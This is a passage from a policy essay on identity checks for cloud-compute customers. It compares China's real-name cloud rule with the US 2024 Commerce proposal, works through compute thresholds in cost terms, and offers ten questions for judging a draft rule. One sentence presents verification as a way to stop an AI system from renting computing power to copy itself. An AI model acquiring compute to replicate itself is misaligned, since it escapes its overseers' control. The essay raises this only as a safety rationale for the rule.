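Companies' ability to leave had different effects in South Korea, India and Russia. In 2009 YouTube avoided the Korean rule by switching off uploads for users who had selected Korea as their country (Open Net, *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012*, 2023). This embarrassed the government and helped show that the rule mainly burdened Korean companies. The VPN companies' departure from India put less pressure on the authorities, perhaps because data centers and cloud companies cannot move their buildings. In Russia many foreign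 hosts had already cut back after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the regulator was telling customers to use domestic providers anyway.

The Korean victory was also incomplete. On the day of the judgment, the court dismissed a challenge to a separate provision that lets investigators ask companies for users' data, according to *Welcoming the Constitutional Court’s Decision against Real Name Registration* (2012), a statement by the Korean civic group PSPD. Websites no longer had to collect names for every comment, but investigators could still request whatever names the sites held. In December 2022 the court upheld, by five votes to four, a rule that people must verify their identity before posting on public institutions' message boards, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

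## How to judge a rule for identifying compute customers

China, Russia and India require people to identify themselves before they rent even a small server. Researchers in the US and Britain have proposed a narrower rule for the few customers who rent enough computing power to train the most capable AI models. Such a rule could help with safety and give officials little power over speech, but only if the details are right, including how much computing power triggers it and who may see the records.

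### What advocates want to collect, and why

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) applies an idea from banking to cloud computing. The US had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on these rentals, arguing that a provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, while the US cannot recall a chip after export. To use that advantage, providers would have to know who their customers were, and US law did not then require them to check.

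They also had safety reasons. If officials knew who was training the largest models, they could talk to those developers about risks early and check whether companies were keeping their voluntary safety promises. A provider that confirmed each large customer was a real legal entity might stop an AI system from renting computing power to copy itself.

The suggested checks would require a company to hand over its registration papers, tax number and lists of directors and board members. Its owners and key staff would give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers. The customer would also describe its intended use in general terms, and the provider would watch for use that did not match, such as signs that a customer who had planned only to run a finished model was training one.

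Providers would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs included unclear funding, a place on a US sanctions list, and senior managers affiliated with research institutions in a "country of concern." The last sign might require a provider to report a startup because one of its directors also taught at a Chinese university.

Egan and Heim wanted providers to count chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), as they already do for billing, and not to read customers' code or data.

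*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for providers. Besides keeping records, they would verify what customers were doing and could enforce the rules by cutting customers off. The researchers interviewed six providers and concluded that data such as power use and traffic between machines would often reveal a large training run. In one earlier experiment, software sorted AI workloads by type with 95 percent accuracy. But conditions in a working data center are less controlled, and the researchers warned that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake could lead to a false report to a regulator.

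They also suggested that providers might one day refuse to run unlicensed models, and that developers might need government approval before putting a model on the market. They presented these as ideas for future research and paired enforcement with an appeals process. Still, these requirements would turn a check on customers into a condition for publishing, as China's filing system does.

### What a threshold means in money

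In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations (individual calculations) for a training run. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how much such a run costs.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, a run of 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $140 million. Finishing in 90 days would require about 32,000 chips.

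Heim and colleagues put the number at around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Their figure implies about half as much useful work per chip as the cheaper assumption used in the table and, at the same rental price, a cost of about $260 million. Rental prices also vary, so the estimate is only accurate to an order of magnitude.

| Threshold (operations) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
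|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 69 million | $139 million | 32,000 |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | $14 million | 3,200 |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | $1.4 million | 320 |
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $139,000 | 32 |
| 10^22 | 6,900 | $14,000 | 3 |

China's real-name cloud rule, by contrast, covers even the cheapest virtual server. A firm with a dozen employees, like the one in Shanghai, would be unlikely to reach even the third row of the table.

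How providers count a customer's computing also matters. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, or about $69 million and $111 million of computing in this example. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity check would lose access. But a customer who split the run equally among three providers would spend about $46 million with each and never trigger the first warning. Banks have the same problem with customers who break up large cash deposits to avoid reports.

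A count that never resets has the opposite fault. A company that used 10,000 chips around the clock to answer users' questions would pass 69 million chip-hours in under ten months without training anything. The rule therefore has to state the period over which chip-hours are counted, and preferably also the kind of work that counts.

### Where the US proposal stands

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule for cloud providers, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It would require providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report any who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

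The department justified identity checks mainly by pointing to foreign hackers, who rent American servers, use them to steal data or spy, and quickly move to new ones. They may also rent through foreign resellers who keep no record of their customers. When the department asked for early comments in 2021, some people replied that skilled attackers would get around the checks, and others that foreign customers would take their business elsewhere.

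Neither duty is in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. The AI reporting duty lost its original legal basis when a January 2025 order revoked Executive Order 14110. The identity duty still has its legal basis in Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021 and which appears in the March 2026 notice extending the underlying national emergency, published in the Federal Register (2026). The Commerce Department could therefore finish the identity duty more easily than the reporting duty. The identity duty has no computing threshold and is the part of the proposal that looks most like China's rule.

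On June 26, 2026, representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The sponsors want to stop China from renting chips it cannot buy. Voluntary reporting gives providers legal protection but does not by itself require them to learn who their customers are.

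Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to call again on December 8, 2026 for the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI and report questionable behavior, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Microsoft had already proposed such checks by 2023. It knows the cloud business well, but large providers can also absorb compliance costs more easily than small competitors.

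In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications to export certain chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). In March it withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026). Neither step settles what will happen to the cloud proposal.

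Outside the US, the Russian and Indian rules on hosting customers remain in force, but neither is aimed at large AI training runs.

### The argument from China

A critic of compute verification could use China's experience to argue as follows:

1. In China, identity duties help the state to trace people and to exclude them from services.
2. Compute verification would create a similar link between a person and a provider that can refuse service.
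3. Officials reuse such links for other purposes where the law allows it.
4. A country that copies the rule therefore takes on a political risk.

Most of China's censorship would survive if the country abolished every identity check, because its censors have other, older tools, most of which don't require anyone's name. This is the obvious objection to the claim about China.

But the argument holds as long as identity requirements help with political control, and they do. They reportedly helped the police find Tan Qindong, a doctor who had questioned a medicinal drink, and they help platforms keep banned users from returning.

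The evidence is thinner for cloud customers. The police traced Tan through a social media registration, not a record of who had rented a server. So anyone who cites China as an argument against compute verification is mostly relying on evidence from other kinds of identity checks.

Compute verification may link identity to activity for far fewer people than China's real-name rules do. At a threshold of 10^26 operations, it would reach only customers with nine-figure budgets. That would exclude dissident bloggers, and the companies that spend $140 million on a training run are already well known. Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect names, billing addresses, payment details and IP addresses, so a rule would mainly add verification and duties to keep, report or act on the records.

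These replies address concerns about ordinary users well, as long as the threshold stays high. They work less well for concerns about developers. A few large customers may run the chatbots that millions of people use, and a government that could order a provider to cut off one of these customers could pressure it over its chatbot's political answers without identifying a single user. The CAC has comparable leverage over Chinese models. That leverage comes from the power to withhold permission, and a rule that only let officials learn who had rented 32,000 chips would add little to it.

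Identity checks do not have to be reused for political control. Banks have checked customers' identities for decades in countries with free elections and a critical press, and those checks cover far more people than a compute threshold would.

But the history of bank checks is only partly reassuring. In Egan and Heim's account, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston caused a sharp rise in reports. So a duty can look harmless for years because nobody enforces it. The purpose of the checks has also expanded from fighting money laundering to fighting terrorist financing as well, though many voters would support that expansion.

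In a more worrying example, Russian officials proposed making hosts refuse servers to listed VPN owners. The hosts already had to identify their customers, and without that check they would have had trouble knowing whom to refuse. Both examples fit the critic's claim, which covers only reuse that the law allows. A legislature can therefore protect against a particular reuse by forbidding it when it creates the records.

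The last objection is that a determined state can build the whole system anyway. China and Russia did not need an American compute rule as a model, and neither would a future authoritarian government elsewhere. This is probably right for an unconstrained government.

This argument is less convincing for a government that still answers to courts and a legislature. To build an identity system, it would have to pass a law, pay for the work and persuade companies to cooperate, and opponents would have time to object. If the system already existed, the government might only have to change a definition. South Korea, a democracy, widened its real-name rule in 2009 by lowering the audience threshold.

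The argument from China is therefore strong against a rule that identifies everyone who rents a server and lets the police see the records on request, but weak against a rule that only identifies a few very large customers. The effect of such a rule depends on its design and legal setting, as Pi and colleagues found with algorithm registers.

### Ten questions for a draft rule

Someone who has to judge a draft can ask these questions in order:

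1. What is the rule for? "Detect foreign training runs above 10^26 operations" is a purpose that a court or a researcher can test. "National security" is not.
2. What triggers it: an amount of computing, the kind of content a model can produce, or just opening an account?
3. Which customers does it cover? It might apply to companies, individuals, foreigners or everyone.
4. What must they hand over? A company's registration number reveals much less than its directors' home addresses.
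5. Who holds the records? If they stay with each provider, one leak or one official request exposes fewer people than it would with a central database.
6. When can officials see the records, and does anyone outside the investigating agency have to approve?
7. Does a customer need the check, or a number or license that depends on it, before publishing a website or a model?
8. How long must the provider keep the records, and when must it delete them?
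9. Who hears an appeal from a customer who loses service, and can the customer keep working in the meantime?
10. When does the rule expire if nobody renews it?

Purpose comes first because the other answers have to be judged against it. A five-year retention period may be reasonable for investigating espionage but not for counting chips. The questions about triggers and customers show how many people the rule reaches, and the next four show what companies and officials could do to them. The last three cover ways to limit the damage if the rule's drafters made a mistake.

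The seventh question matters most for political control, because an official who can withhold permission to publish may not need to find an offense, whereas police who have a customer's name still do.

### China's cloud duty and the US proposal compared

The Chinese column covers Article 21 of the anti-fraud law and the surrounding provisions. The US column describes the 2024 proposal as written, including the AI reporting duty that has since lost its legal basis.

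| Question | China's cloud duty | US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fighting fraud; also "social stability and national security" | Helping law enforcement obtain records; preventing foreign cyberattacks; national security |
| Trigger | Signing up for any cloud service | Opening any account, even a free trial; for AI reports, technical conditions the department would set |
| Customers | Everyone | Foreign customers and foreign owners |
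| Data | "Real identity," with no list of details | Name, address, payment details, email, phone number, internet addresses and times of access |
| Holder | Provider | Provider or its foreign reseller |
| Official access | Police, with broad duties on companies to assist | Law enforcement on request; the department receives the names in AI training reports |
| Link to publishing | None in Article 21, but websites need a separate filing through the host | None |
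| Retention | Not stated in Article 21 | At least two years after the account closes or its last use; no maximum |
| Appeal | Petition against some suspensions; none specified for a refused sign-up | Provider designs its own remedy |
| Expiry | None | No end date, but depends on a yearly emergency renewal |

The US proposal is better in some important ways. It would not make customers get a number before putting a site online. It lists the data that providers must collect, and it leaves out national ID numbers because the department thought collecting them was burdensome and unnecessary. Most American customers would not have to be verified, although they would still have to give enough information to show that they were American.

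The two rules differ less in coverage than one might expect. If the Shanghai company rented a small virtual server from an American provider, it would have to identify itself and anyone who owned at least a quarter of it or had substantial control over it. An exiled journalist outside the US who used an American server to publish news about their home government would also have to identify themselves. The American rule is not aimed at the journalist, but the provider would still have to record the journalist's name, address and every login to manage the account.

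The proposal is meant to help American investigators, but it could also help authoritarian governments find their critics. It would require American providers to make their foreign resellers check and record customers' identities. A reseller in an authoritarian country would then hold a list of local people who rent American servers, and the police could demand that list under local law. The department could reduce this risk by exempting small accounts or by letting resellers delete identity documents after checking them.

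Limits on access are weak in both countries. The US proposal would bar providers from passing records to third parties unless the transfer was consistent with the rule or otherwise "lawful," so protection depends on what other laws allow. American investigators often need a court's approval to obtain private data, but the proposal does not itself require that approval for these records.

The proposal would also let the Secretary of Commerce exempt a provider from checking customers' identities if it ran a good program for detecting abuse. In deciding, the Secretary would consider whether the provider voluntarily cooperated with law enforcement. An exemption could spare thousands of harmless customers from identity checks, but the provider would watch accounts more closely and have a business reason to please investigators.

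The Chinese law is more specific about appeals in one respect. When a company suspends an account on suspicion of fraud, Article 32 requires it to give the reason, explain how to object, and restore service immediately if the objection succeeds. The law does not give these protections to customers whom a provider turns away at sign-up under Article 21. A provider that neglects its real-name duties faces a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about US$740,000) in serious cases, so it has good reason to refuse anyone whose papers look doubtful.

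The US proposal's yearly renewal is a weak form of expiry. The president has to extend the emergency it rests on each year, and the Federal Register shows that the latest extension runs for a year from April 1, 2026. But the emergency has lasted through three changes of president since Obama declared it in 2015. A rule that lapsed on a set date unless Congress voted to renew it would force more debate.

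### How the trigger changes who is covered

A compute rule's trigger determines whether it reaches AI laboratories or political speakers. The table applies four possible triggers to five imaginary customers. The content trigger resembles China's public-opinion test and covers any AI model that offers political material to the public.

| Customer | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^23 operations | Content trigger | Every rented server |
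|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory training a public chatbot for $140 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bank training an equally large private model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| University group spending $200,000 on a biology model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opposition party adapting a chatbot on one chip over a weekend | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Student running a hiking website | No | No | No | Yes |

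Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^23 operations would add smaller customers, including university groups and small companies, many of them harmless. But a customer that only adapted an existing model would still escape identification. That work would take a weekend, cost $96 and use about 7 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the higher threshold.

A content trigger changes the kind of customer covered, because it applies to the party but not to the bank. If lawmakers joined it to the threshold with "and," the rule would cover only very large models that discuss politics. If they used "or," it would cover the party's chatbot as well.

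The US proposal may leave room for such a trigger. Its definition of a reportable AI model lists capabilities that could help with cyberattacks, including "disinformation or misinformation generation and/or propagation." That phrase alone would not have made a small chatbot reportable, because the model also had to meet technical conditions. But the Commerce Department would have set those conditions and could have changed them later. The proposal's general definition of malicious cyber activity covers attacks on computers, networks and data, but not false statements, so the proposal could have covered hacking without the phrase.

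There are good safety reasons to lower a threshold over time. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing, so Egan and Heim wanted the government to review the number regularly. They also acknowledged that their scheme would miss some small, specialized models that already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. A regulator who took those dangers seriously might keep lowering the threshold until the rule covered thousands of ordinary customers. Falling prices would have a similar effect even if the number stayed the same. If chip-hours cost half as much, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, and more companies could afford one.

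A legislature could let the regulator raise the threshold on its own but require a new law to lower it or to add a test based on content. The drawback for safety is that a regulator who discovered that a $1 million training run could produce a dangerous model would have to wait for lawmakers to act. Lawmakers could shorten the wait by letting the regulator lower the threshold temporarily, with the change lapsing after, say, six months unless they approved it.
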